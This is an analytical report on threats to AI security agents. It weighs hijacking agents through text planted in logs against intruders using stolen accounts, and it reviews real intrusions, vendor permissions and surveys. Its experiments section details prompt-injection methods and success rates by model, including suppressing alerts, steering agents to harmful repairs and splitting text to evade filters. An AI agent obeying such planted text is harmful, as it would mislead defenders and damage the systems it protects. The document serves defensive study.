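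Mandiant recommended multifactor authentication for remote access, stricter limits on what an account can see in the organisation's cloud systems, and closer monitoring when someone registers a new login device. Google Cloud reports that the group's activity declined after law enforcement actions in 2024 against people allegedly connected with it, but warns that groups often pause after arrests and then recover.

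### One login for many tools

UNC3944 could reach so many products because its victims used single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once to an identity provider, such as Okta, and then open connected applications without logging in to each one. An intruder who steals the resulting session can open those applications the same way.

The method has become common in campaigns to steal data from companies and extort them. CrowdStrike's *Defending Against CORDIAL SPIDER and SNARKY SPIDER with Falcon Shield* describes two groups active since October 2025. A caller claims to be from IT support and sends the employee to a fake login page. The page passes everything to the real login service, so the employee sees a normal login and the intruder receives a working session. In most cases CrowdStrike observed, that session gave the intruder access to the identity provider and, through it, the company's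 connected applications. One of the groups, SNARKY SPIDER, began copying data out in under an hour.

Mandiant has also warned of a growing number of intrusions that combine phone calls with fake login pages, The Hacker News reports in *Mandiant Finds ShinyHunters-Style Vishing Attacks Stealing MFA to Breach SaaS Platforms* (2026). These intrusions resemble the work of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for extortion. Alspach (2026) reports in *10 Major Cyberattacks And Data Breaches In 2026 (So Far)* that one tally linked ShinyHunters to more than half of the year's confirmed "mega-breaches" by the end of May.

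These intruders wanted customer records, contracts and other documents. CrowdStrike names SharePoint, HubSpot and Google Workspace among the services they took data from, none of which is a security console. If a company has connected its security console to single sign-on, a session stolen from a security analyst would open that too, with the analyst's permissions, though a salesperson's session normally would not. These cases show that an intruder can use one session to reach several ordinary tools, and the evidence that security tools can be among them comes from UNC3944. A security agent may likewise hold permissions in several tools.

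CrowdStrike blames the way customers had configured their systems, not flaws in the applications. Many customers had no phishing-resistant authentication, and many gave employees access to more sensitive data than their jobs required. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest because it sells a product to detect these attacks, but the two weaknesses it names match those in CISA's advice after the Stryker attack.

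Intruders can also use software's own credentials to move between organisations. In October 2026, ConnectWise, which supplies software to companies that run other firms' IT, suspended its Cloud Backup service. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026) reports that these companies said an attacker had used compromised credentials to enter tenants, each customer's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, which used an AI agent named ARTEX to work faster.

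The AI agent in this case belonged to the attackers, who abused a supplier's application credentials and did not need to deceive a defender's agent. The case is therefore similar to the theft of a security agent's key. A login prompt on an employee's phone offers little protection here, because an application does not log in that way. Customers can limit the damage by giving a supplier's application few permissions, and they or the supplier can cancel credentials after a theft.

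### What a compromised machine allows

An intruder may control a machine without holding any account that opens a console. In early February 2026, the security company Huntress dealt with such an intruder, who had logged in to a company's remote-access service with stolen credentials for an account that had no multifactor authentication. After exploring the network, the intruder ran a program on a machine to shut down its security software.

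The program relied on a driver from a legitimate forensic tool. The driver ran in the core of the operating system, where it could override ordinary programs. Its certificate had expired in 2010 and the issuer had later revoked it, but Windows still accepted the driver. The attacker's program looked for 59 security processes from most of the major vendors and checked again every second so it could stop any that restarted.

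Huntress compared login records from the remote-access service with activity on the affected machines, and quarantined those machines before the attacker could deploy ransomware. Huntress notes that its security software was not among the 59 products the attacker targeted. A customer that relied on one of those products might have had much less warning.

Multifactor authentication on the remote-access account would probably have stopped the attacker at the start. Huntress also recommends Windows settings that block drivers with known weaknesses. These settings depend on a list that Microsoft usually updates once or twice a year, so they cannot block a driver that nobody has reported.

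An intruder who can do this gains nothing by persuading an agent to disable security on the same machine. But shutting down the software on one machine doesn't remove records that other systems have already collected. In this case, Huntress reconstructed the attack partly from logs kept by the remote-access service. A hijacked agent could, in principle, have helped the attacker by dismissing the resulting alert, since the driver could not affect evidence held on other systems.

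*EvilEDR* (Alachkar, Gaastra et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can also use EDR software on a compromised machine as an attack tool, whereas earlier research looked at how attackers evade security software or interfere with it. The software can run the attacker's commands, transfer files and collect information that helps the attacker move to other machines. Defenders may overlook it because it looks like a legitimate program and communicates with trusted internet addresses.

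The attacker can even use it to isolate the machine from the network. Unlike isolation by defenders using Microsoft's product, this can cut the defenders' monitoring and response channels. An intruder on one machine can therefore perform a response action there without touching the organisation's console or its agent, and this form of the action may suit the intruder better.

*EvilEDR* is a research demonstration, so it shows that the method can work but not how often criminals use it. Alachkar and colleagues also found that defenders can detect and limit it. Checking machines for unexpected security products would be an obvious first step for organisations.

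Both methods act on a machine the intruder already controls. A hijacked agent could add more by affecting a second machine, but intruders often reach one without an agent. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the point of entry to other systems. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of gaining access.

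These times make some hijacking plans impractical. The intruder who moved to another system in 27 seconds would have done so well within the five minutes that Google's triage agent waits by default. An intruder who takes the average 29 minutes would still be at work when the agent started. But the average covers only intrusions in which the intruder reached another system. An intruder stuck on one machine has no breakout time and has the most to gain from an agent that can reach other systems.

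### What a stolen account costs an intruder

The formula for marginal gain doesn't include how hard it is to get an account, which varies widely. If Gal is right about Stryker, the attackers may have needed only old passwords stolen by someone else's malware. UNC3944 had to research individual employees and hold convincing conversations in English with help desk staff. The groups that CrowdStrike tracks also had to build an imitation of each company's login page and get an employee to use it during a call.

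A stolen session eventually expires, so after the first login these groups registered their own devices for multifactor authentication, often after removing the employee's. Registration can trigger a warning email to the employee. The intruders deleted these emails, and SNARKY SPIDER created mailbox rules to delete any new message containing words such as "alert" or "incident". Each step can reduce the chance that the employee notices, but it also leaves traces that defenders can look for. CrowdStrike describes detections for such mailbox rules and for a single device registered to several accounts.

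Logins can also give an intruder away. Defenders compare a login's location, device and time with the employee's usual pattern. Intruders try to match that pattern, and many pay for residential proxies, which send their traffic through home internet connections. CrowdStrike says its product can still detect small differences, but it gives no detection rate. In the Huntress case, the logs recorded a refused login from a different address one minute before the successful one. These risks are all part of d, the expected loss from exposure when an intruder uses a stolen account directly, and an outsider who plants text in a log avoids them.

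Defenders can also revoke a stolen account. A password reset may not be enough if the intruder has registered a device or, as reportedly happened at Stryker, created another administrator account, because defenders then have to find and remove those too. Stryker said it had to "regain access" to its systems as well as remove the intruder. Defenders also have to act quickly, because revoking an account at 9 a.m. would not have restored any of the devices wiped between 5 and 8.

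Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise "underpinned 83% of compromises" in the second half of 2025. Figures like this can make stolen accounts seem more reliable than they are, because they count only successful intrusions. The 83% doesn't measure what share of attackers with stolen credentials got in, or what they could do once inside.

Failed attempts to use stolen credentials affect the comparison with hijacking in two ways. If a thief has a password but can't pass the login check, a working account is harder to get. If the thief logs in and finds that the account can only view alerts, or that a wipe needs someone else's approval, q is lower for that action. Few published cases show either kind of failure, because little happens afterwards that anyone would report. Huntress's case is a partial exception, since the attacker got in and disabled security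 software but never deployed ransomware. The Stryker and BlackCat cases therefore justify a high q only for an intruder whose account already covers the target and the action, as the reported accounts did. They are weak evidence about the typical stolen analyst account, which may have a narrower role.

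## What product documents and surveys say agents may do

An intruder who hijacks an agent can at most use its permissions and influence the people and software that act on its conclusions. Vendors' documentation lists the permissions each product needs or allows, and surveys give a rougher idea of what customers have chosen.

### Four levels of permission

A read-only agent can search records but change nothing. An agent that recommends also proposes a response, which a person then carries out. An agent that acts after approval prepares the action and waits for someone to accept it, while an agent that acts alone needs no approval.

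When an agent's action requires approval, a person can refuse a proposal based on planted text. But that person may rely on the agent's own explanation of the case and approve the proposal anyway.

The levels apply to individual actions, because one agent may close alerts on its own but only recommend isolating a machine. They can also change while an agent is in use. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes controls that assess each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, require human intervention or shut it down.

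### Microsoft's agents

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts automatically when a supported alert appears. Microsoft says it needs permission to read security data, manage alerts and, for phishing reports, read email. None of these permissions lets it disable an account or isolate a device. The agent closes alerts it classifies as false and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as genuine.

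The alerts the agent can close include those for possible log tampering, credential theft tools and the disabling of security tools, though many of these are still in preview. If an intruder convinces the agent that such an alert is false, the agent closes it without involving a person. Microsoft says in FAQs about six of its earlier security agents that none takes irreversible actions, and that staff can easily reverse a change to an alert's status. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and criminal intruders who spread through a network do so within half an hour on average.

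Newer agents cover more alerts. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the general release of Perception, a set of cooperating security agents. Its triage agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. Another agent investigates confirmed attacks and recommends responses such as containing an account or isolating a device, while security teams approve critical actions. The agents can now read data from some other companies' products, which gives an intruder more places to plant text for them to read.

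Some of Microsoft's other security features contain attacks without approval. Microsoft says its automatic attack disruption has isolated machines, disabled compromised accounts and blocked malicious addresses since 2023. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a preview feature, on by default, that shields unpatched systems and applies its controls autonomously during an attack. Microsoft calls this feature AI-based, but that doesn't necessarily mean a language model reads text an attacker could have written. These features are stronger evidence that Microsoft lets software act without approval than that planted text could trigger the same actions.

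A customer who sets up the triage agent chooses the identity it runs under. Microsoft recommends creating a new agent identity in Entra, its login and permissions service. The customer can instead connect an existing user account, and the agent then inherits that account's permissions.

The choice matters because Entra restricts agent identities. Microsoft bars them from the Global Administrator and User Administrator roles, and its list of allowed roles omits Intune Administrator. So an agent identity couldn't hold either of the roles the attackers reportedly used at Stryker. The allowed roles do include Exchange Administrator, which has broad powers over an organisation's email.

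Administrators can give an agent individual permissions as well as roles. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports an attempt to assign 1,041 of these permissions to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that the tester classed as dangerous.

Microsoft warns that an agent's connected user account can't use Privileged Identity Management, the Microsoft feature that grants roles for a limited time, because the agent has to work in the background for long periods. The agent may therefore hold powers all the time that an analyst with the same role has only when needed. In that case, hijacking the agent would give an attacker standing access that stolen analyst credentials might not provide.

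The triage agent can also store lessons from analysts' feedback on email alerts. An analyst with at least the agent's permissions can submit a lesson, but rejecting one requires the Security Administrator role. Someone with a stolen analyst account could try to teach the agent to dismiss a certain kind of phishing email, and the lesson would stay until an administrator rejected it. Microsoft runs basic checks on each lesson and records who submitted it.

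### Agents from CrowdStrike, Google and Palo Alto Networks

According to CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI*, the product takes no automated response actions unless the customer configures them, and its prebuilt agents only provide information, summaries and recommendations. Customers can also build their own agents and decide which actions need approval. They can use CrowdStrike's *Charlotte Agentic SOAR* to set each workflow anywhere from human approval to fully autonomous execution.

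CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* (2025) describes the autonomous end of that range, where the software isolates a machine and stops malicious processes as soon as it detects a threat. A customer has to switch on this automatic response, so it is consistent with the cautious default.

CrowdStrike says that Charlotte AI's responses respect the permissions the user already has, which makes sense when an analyst is asking the questions. Custom agents may start without an analyst present. For these, CrowdStrike lists role-based permissions and a set of authorised tools, but those controls don't show whether each agent has its own account.

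Once a customer has opted in, Google's triage agent investigates alerts automatically by default, but it leaves containment to the customer's playbooks. According to Google Cloud's *Manage actions in playbooks*, a playbook runs automatically until it reaches a step marked as manual, then waits for a particular person or role. A playbook therefore requires approval only where its builder has added a manual step. It acts on other products through integrations that the customer has configured, so what it can do to contain a threat depends on those integrations' permissions.

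The position of the manual step also matters. In an example from Google Cloud's *Adoption Guide*, an analyst answers a multiple-choice question about whether an alert is genuine. If the analyst chooses "true positive", a set of containment steps runs automatically. If an agent's findings inform that answer, an intruder only has to mislead the analyst about the verdict, because nobody reviews the containment steps separately.

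Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Response (Preview)* describes a feature, off by default, in the company's Cortex XSIAM product. Once the feature is on, a rule can start an agent, which works on its own but pauses before any action marked as sensitive. A user with permission to interact with agents must then approve or decline the action. The protection depends on which actions are marked as sensitive and who has that permission. An intruder using a stolen account with that permission could approve a hijacked agent's request, even if the account was not allowed to perform the action directly.

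### How permissions come to span several tools

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes agents that chain actions across systems while "no single human explicitly approves each step". An agent can get access to those systems through its identity, its connections or its links with other agents.

Microsoft distinguishes between agents that act on behalf of a user, agents that act as an application, and agents that have their own user identity. An agent acting on a user's behalf uses that person's access for a particular request. One with its own user identity keeps its access and can accumulate more over time. Administrators can also attach permissions to a template, and every agent identity created from that template inherits them.

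Connections to other products also widen an agent's reach. Charlotte Agentic SOAR has connectors for identity, cloud, network and collaboration tools. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Google has previewed an agent that decides what background it needs on a user and fetches it from outside systems such as Workday and ServiceNow. These lookups expand what the agent can read, but not what it can change. The *IOC Containment Runbook*, a set of instructions for containing malicious addresses and files, goes further by combining SIEM, case management and threat intelligence tools, and potentially EDR and firewall tools.

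Agents can also pass work to one another, and in CrowdStrike's product, context carries over from one agent to the next. If planted text leads a read-only agent to a false conclusion, that agent could pass the conclusion to one that can act. An organisation therefore has to count the permissions of every agent and playbook that uses the first agent's output when it assesses what an intruder could trigger.

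### One phishing email and four systems

Suppose a company has built a custom agent connected to its mail, identity, endpoint and firewall systems, and lets it act alone. An employee reports a phishing email. The agent reads the message, finds that 40 colleagues received it and deletes their copies. Sign-in records show that someone has used one colleague's account from an unfamiliar address, so the agent disables the account. EDR records show that the attachment started a program on the same colleague's laptop, so the agent isolates the laptop. Finally, it sets the firewall to block the address the program contacted. Microsoft's triage agent, with the permissions listed above, would have stopped after judging the report.

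The sender controls much of what the agent reads here, including the message and the attachment's name. The table compares the agent's permissions with those of three invented employee roles. Real companies divide these roles differently.

| System | Agent | Junior analyst | Senior analyst | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read and delete messages | Read reported messages | Read and delete messages | Read and delete messages, change mail rules |
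| Identity | Disable accounts | View sign-ins | Disable accounts | Disable and create accounts, grant roles |
| Endpoint | Isolate machines | View alerts | Isolate machines, run scripts | Isolate machines, run scripts, remove protection |
| Firewall | Block addresses | Request a block | Request a block | Change any rule |

By hijacking the agent, an intruder with the junior analyst's account could gain a new action in each of the four systems. An intruder with the senior analyst's account would gain only the ability to block addresses, and that account can run scripts on machines, which the agent can't. An intruder with an administrator's account would gain no new actions.

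The agent's actions in this example all remove something or cut off access. An intruder could use them to lock out the people responding to an attack, but not to log in anywhere. Permission to reverse a containment would be more useful to the intruder. Microsoft (2026) lists both disabling and enabling an account among Defender's identity response actions. If a company let its agent do both, an intruder who had lost a stolen account might be able to get it back through the agent.

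### Whether this reach is special

Like an agent, a stolen single sign-on session can give an attacker access to many tools at once. In mid-October 2026 Microsoft began introducing a Defender workflow that lets staff disable some or all of a person's linked accounts together, including accounts in some non-Microsoft applications. An attacker who stole the session of an analyst with sufficient privileges could use the same workflow.

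However, single sign-on lets a user into an application without adding permissions inside it. The senior analyst in the example might be able to open the firewall's console but not change a rule. The agent can block addresses because the company gave it work normally divided between two teams. Another company might give its agent less access than a junior analyst has.

A security agent therefore has unusual reach only if an organisation combines several jobs in one agent, leaves on powers that staff must request, or exempts the agent from a second approval. Fierce Network's *CrowdStrike* quotes CrowdStrike vice-president Chris Stewart, who thinks organisations are giving AI agents complete access to their data and infrastructure. Stewart gave no figures and was talking about business agents in general.

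### How many organisations let AI act without approval

Surveys give very different results, largely because their questions differ. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) comes closest to covering security agents. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, found that 86% of respondents do not allow AI to take even small remediation actions without human oversight, and that 74% are limiting AI's autonomous actions in their SOC until its explanations improve. The survey sampled more than 1,500 security chiefs, IT leaders, administrators and practitioners, according to Darktrace's account published by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit.

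This leaves about 14% who may allow some action without oversight. But "oversight" could mean approving each action beforehand or reviewing it later, so some of the 86% may have agents that act without prior approval. Others in that group may have no agent to restrict, since only 67% said they used agentic AI. Darktrace acknowledges in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that some respondents may have misidentified the types of AI they use.

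Kai, another seller of AI security products, surveyed 500 chief information security officers (CISOs) and found a higher share, 32%, allowing automated remediation without human approval, according to THE Journal's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026). Kai asked about vulnerability management, where remediation often means installing an update. A company might automate updates and still require approval to isolate a server.

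The Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey covered AI agents of every kind and received 418 responses. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 13% had fully autonomous deployments. Another 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but required human review for riskier ones, and 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. Respondents could reasonably disagree about whether isolating one laptop is low-risk. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Token Security, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

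In *The End of Human Speed Security*, a report from the software security company Snyk, 50% of security leaders report that AI already makes decisions and takes actions without direct human review, though Snyk adds that "some of this is perceived". The wording covers AI anywhere in a business, including software development, so the figure can't be compared with Darktrace's 14% as a measure of containment.

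Security leaders' attitudes are also a poor guide to how they configure agents. In Strike48's *2026 State of Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of 100 security leaders, 84% agreed that agents should do first-level SOC work, but only 22% were ready to automate even its basic tasks. SecurityBrief UK reports that a mid-2025 Oxford Economics survey of CISOs in nine countries also found caution about autonomous decisions.

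### How many share credentials among agents

Credential sharing appears to be common. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, which covers AI agents generally, reports that 32% of organisations give every agent its own managed identity with limited permissions. The rest said either that some agents share credentials or that their agents mostly run on shared keys and on accounts belonging to people or other software. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) combines these two answers into a single figure, so a company with two agents on one key counts the same as a company where nearly every agent shares credentials.

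Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs, surveyed 919 executives and practitioners, according to Claw Times. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports Gravitee's finding that 45.6% of organisations use shared keys when one agent identifies itself to another, and that 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. A separate VentureBeat survey covered 108 enterprises, according to Claw Times. With a sample that small, a result of 32% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, even if VentureBeat had chosen the respondents at random.

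Sharing credentials between agents mainly helps an attacker who steals them. If a triage agent and a containment agent use the same key, whoever steals it can do everything either agent can, while someone who hijacks the triage agent still has only that agent's tools. Sharing also makes it harder to tell from the records which agent acted.

Survey respondents may not know their own agents' settings. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives by a company that sells identity software, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents are, what they can access or what they may do. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that in another survey, commissioned by the identity company Strata, 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls.

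Product documents describe defaults and options but don't show what each customer has switched on, so they can't fill this gap. Customers' configurations would provide better evidence, such as the number of playbooks that isolate a machine after an AI verdict without a manual step.

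## How reliably planted text controls an agent in experiments

An intruder's gain depends on the agent's permissions and on p in the marginal-gain formula, the chance that planted text makes the agent take the action the intruder wants. Researchers have measured success rates from 0% to more than 95% in controlled experiments. Much of that range comes from differences in which models they tested and what they counted as success.

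### Eight models and 32 planted texts

*LogJack* comes closest to measuring control over an agent's actions, because it records the exact commands the agent issues. Harsh Shah, an independent researcher, ran the tests on 9 and 10 April 2026. The agents looked for faults in cloud systems rather than investigating attacks, but they read logs similar to those a defensive agent reads and had tools for making changes.

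Shah prepared 42 log samples, including error reports and output from software builds. Ten were harmless controls, and the other 32 contained planted text with one of five aims: raising an account's permissions, copying data out, changing a configuration, creating new resources or running the attacker's code. Some of the planted text was blatant, and some resembled routine operating advice.

In each trial, an agent could read the prepared records with three tools and request commands with two others. The test software intercepted every command before it ran and ended the trial at the first dangerous one. Shah tried each planted text five times on each of eight models, for 160 trials per model, then repeated the experiment with two other sets of instructions to the agent.

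The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted command. The influence rate is the share in which the agent issued any dangerous command. The table gives the results for agents told they could investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Dangerous commands on harmless logs | Noticed the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
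| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

An intruder who doesn't know which model an agent uses could therefore have almost any chance of success. Even two models from the same developer, Anthropic, gave different results.

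Sonnet could still be hijacked, even though no text succeeded in 160 trials. The 95% confidence interval for its hijack rate runs up to 2.3%, and the real uncertainty is larger because that calculation treats the trials as independent, while each text was used in five of them. Repeated trials of a text can give the same result each time. GPT-4o resisted one blatant text in all five trials and obeyed one disguised text in all five. The experiment is therefore closer to a sample of 32 texts than of 160, and a new text could succeed much more or less often.

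Six of the texts were meant to make the agent run the attacker's code, which would be especially valuable to an outsider seeking a foothold. Llama and Gemini each issued such a command in 29 of 30 trials and GPT-4o did so in 22, but neither Claude model ever did. The agents had a general command line, which many security agents lack. An agent that can only isolate machines or disable accounts can't run an intruder's code, however easily planted text influences it.

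### Disturbing an agent without steering it

Sonnet never issued a planted command, but it issued a different dangerous command in 31 of 160 trials. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the attack logs evidently affected its behaviour. These unplanted commands are little help to an intruder who needs the agent to isolate one particular server. They might help an intruder who only wants to keep the defenders busy, since staff would have to find and reverse the unwanted changes.

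Opus issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials and 18% of harmless ones, so its influence rate is not evidence that planted text made it more dangerous overall. Its hijack rate is better evidence of the text's effect, because the model is unlikely to have produced the attacker's exact command by chance. The comparison with harmless logs is rough because some of them described incidents that staff had already fixed, to test whether a model would repeat an old repair.

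Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of harmless trials. An organisation that gave such an agent command-line access would have a serious problem even without an attack.

Both Claude models noticed the planted text in most trials, but sometimes issued dangerous commands anyway. Gemini once recognised a text as suspicious and removed an address that would have received stolen data, but still issued the rest of the command. The test software intercepted the command, which would otherwise have changed a setting on a live system. An organisation therefore can't assume that an agent that spots an attack will act safely.

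Shah identified dangerous commands with an unvalidated list of text patterns, so some commands counted in the influence rate may have been reasonable repairs. The hijack rate is less affected because it also requires an exact match.

### Telling the agent not to act

In the second set of trials, Shah told the agents to report their findings and not make any fixes. Hijack rates fell to zero for four models. Opus and Qwen each issued a planted command once in 160 trials, and Gemini did so three times. Llama still issued planted commands in 30% of trials. No model issued a dangerous command on the harmless logs.

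The instruction takes almost no effort to add, and an organisation whose agent is only meant to investigate has good reason to include it. However, it leaves the agent's permissions in place, as Llama's results show, so it protects less than making the agent read-only.

These trials counted commands, not advice. An agent that obeys the instruction could still recommend the attacker's remedy to an analyst.

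A third set of instructions urged the agents to apply fixes directly. With these instructions, GPT-4o tried to run the attacker's code in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, while Llama did so in 19, down from 29.

### Changing what the agent reports

Many security agents produce a verdict or a summary instead of a command. Pandey and Bhujang tested this kind of work in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They used only gpt-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, and gave it no tools. For each task, they generated 200 log entries and planted text in the 120 that recorded attacks. They combined four styles of planted text, three tasks and four levels of defence, making 48 conditions.

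When the undefended model labelled log entries, planted text that falsely claimed authority led it to label 68% of the attacks benign. Text that imitated the structure of the log succeeded 17% of the time. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked, and neither did text made to look encoded. The model caught every attack in those last two conditions, so it was probably not missing many on its own, and the 68% can be attributed to the planted text.

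Summaries were easier to manipulate. Text imitating the log's structure succeeded 96% of the time without defences. The model usually left the attack out, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act, and it rarely called the attack benign outright. A monitoring tool that looked only for a "benign" label would have missed nearly all of these cases. When the model had to recommend a response, the same style of text succeeded 39% of the time.

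The labelling task most resembles the verdict that Google's triage agent passes to a playbook, so the 68% is more relevant than the 96% to an intruder who wants software to close an alert automatically. The 96% matters where an analyst relies on the agent's summary. Getting an alert closed gives an intruder time but no new access, and neither figure measures how often planted text can trigger response actions. Both figures also come from tests on artificial log entries.

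A larger study, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tested three production models with LogInject, a collection of 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which contain planted text. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%. Splitting the text across several log entries, which can defeat filters that check one entry at a time, still worked 76.4% of the time.

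None of LogInject's four goals is a response action, but a false alarm about a healthy machine could trigger one if a playbook acts on the verdict.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, another experiment on summaries of security logs, counted 362 successes in 2,250 runs (16.1%), using five open-source models under nine conditions. LogInject's average is about five times as high, but the two experiments used different models, texts and definitions of success, so averaging their rates would not give a sensible estimate of p for any real agent.

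### Persuading an agent to make a harmful repair

Pasquini and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) measured how often their false explanations of faults led an IT operations agent to choose a harmful remedy. Their attack tool, AIOpsDoom, promoted three such remedies: adding an untrusted software source, downgrading a program to a version with known flaws, and loosening a security setting.

They tested each of those remedies with three test applications, two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, running every combination five times for a total of 180 trials. A trial counted as a success if the agent's final remedy matched the attacker's. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 of its decisions by hand.

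The attack succeeded in 90% of trials overall. The rate was 97% for an imitation social network, 92% for an online shop and 82% for a hotel booking system. In the booking system, attackers could write only to records of web addresses, and the standard encoding of those addresses garbled much of the planted text. The attack succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%).

GPT-4o had a hijack rate of only 52.5% in *LogJack*. The studies used different texts and agents, and they also defined success differently. *LogJack* required the exact planted command, while Pasquini and colleagues accepted any remedy equivalent to the attacker's. Their measure may be better for an intruder who needs a particular result, however the agent words the command. But it also counts remedies that an agent only proposed, which a person or another program could still stop.

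The researchers tried ten familiar injection wordings in the setting where their own attack had worked best, and none produced the chosen remedy. In 53.6% of those runs, the agent recognised a malicious actor or an automated attack. This fits Pandey and Bhujang's result for blunt orders. A test that uses only well-known wordings would make an agent look safer than it is.

The agents often added accurate details that the attacker had not supplied. One agent accepted a false explanation about a web server and then included the server's exact version in its report. A correct detail beside the false diagnosis could make the harmful repair look well researched to an analyst. The experiment did not measure how often people would approve such a repair, so the 90% figure isn't a success rate for agents that need approval.

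The attack does not need an alert to start the agent. Pasquini and colleagues repeated it with the agent inspecting the system on a schedule, using the agent and model combination they considered hardest to attack. It succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

### Defences in the experiments

Filters that scan text for injections performed badly on logs. In *LogJack*, Google's filter caught none of the 32 planted texts, and Microsoft's filter and an open-source filter each caught one, although all three detected the same texts outside a log. Pasquini and colleagues tried three detectors, of which two caught nothing and the third caught 15%.

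Pandey and Bhujang reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8% by marking log fields as untrusted and restricting the model to prepared answers. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, stricter instructions and output checks, and 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built, blocked every attack in their tests. It finds the parts of a log that outsiders can write and replaces them with neutral labels before the agent reads them. The agent solved ordinary faults almost as often with the defence (17 of 36 runs) as without it (18).

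It is less clear that AIOpsShield would suit a security agent. Someone investigating an attack may need the username, web address or command line that an attacker used, because it shows what the attacker tried to do, while an engineer looking for a broken database connection seldom needs to know what username a visitor typed. Replacing such text with a label would protect the agent but could hide the evidence. Repeated values get the same label, so the agent could still see that one unknown username appeared in several records.

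The defence also assumes that attackers write only through the public entry points it has catalogued. An intruder who controls a machine can also choose program names and command lines, so the catalogue would have to include them.

### Three steps and twenty attempts

A hijack rate usually describes one command, but an intruder may need several. Suppose someone wants an agent to disable two administrators' accounts and isolate a server so that nobody can interrupt a theft. If each step succeeds 8.8% of the time, as with Opus, and the steps are independent, the chance of all three is

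0.088 × 0.088 × 0.088 ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07%.

The intruder would need about 1,500 attempts on average to complete the three-step sequence once. At Llama's rate of 86.2% per step, the full sequence would succeed about 64% of the time.

The arithmetic is much kinder to an intruder who needs one action and can keep trying. At 8.8%, each attempt fails 91.2% of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

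1 − 0.912²⁰ ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

No attempt hijacked Sonnet, but if the true success rate were 2.3%, the upper end of the confidence interval, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 37% of the time. A low rate per attempt is therefore little reassurance when an outsider can send unlimited text, though it is more reassuring when the attack needs several separate actions.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Opus's 8.8% represents 14 hijacks in 160 trials, and three texts that almost always worked could have produced all 14. In that case, an intruder with one of those texts would probably succeed on the first attempt, while an intruder with one of the other 29 might fail however many times they tried. If success depended entirely on the text, an intruder with a randomly chosen text would have an 8.8% chance whether they tried once or 20 times. The three-step attack would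 also succeed 8.8% of the time if the same text controlled every step. The figures of 0.07% for three steps and 84% for 20 attempts assume independence, so the real chances could be very different.

VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 98% after only 20. All 200 attempts failed in more than a fifth of cases, so some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others.

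Repeating an attempt doesn't help against some obstacles, such as a logging system that cuts off the field before the planted text ends or an agent that has no permission to disable accounts. An intruder can change the wording or find another field, but has to know what went wrong, and an outsider usually can't see the agent's reasoning.

The outsider may still be able to test the result of a harmful repair by checking whether a public service now has the weakness they wanted. A suppressed alert is harder to confirm, because if nothing happens after an attack, the agent may have dismissed the alert or the defenders may be watching quietly.

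Each attempt also leaves its planted text in the logs. In Pasquini and colleagues' main tests, an alert required more than 100 web errors within a minute, so twenty separate attempts would create over 2,000 errors. Busy public websites receive many junk requests, so the errors might not stand out at first, but an investigator who knew what to look for could find them later.

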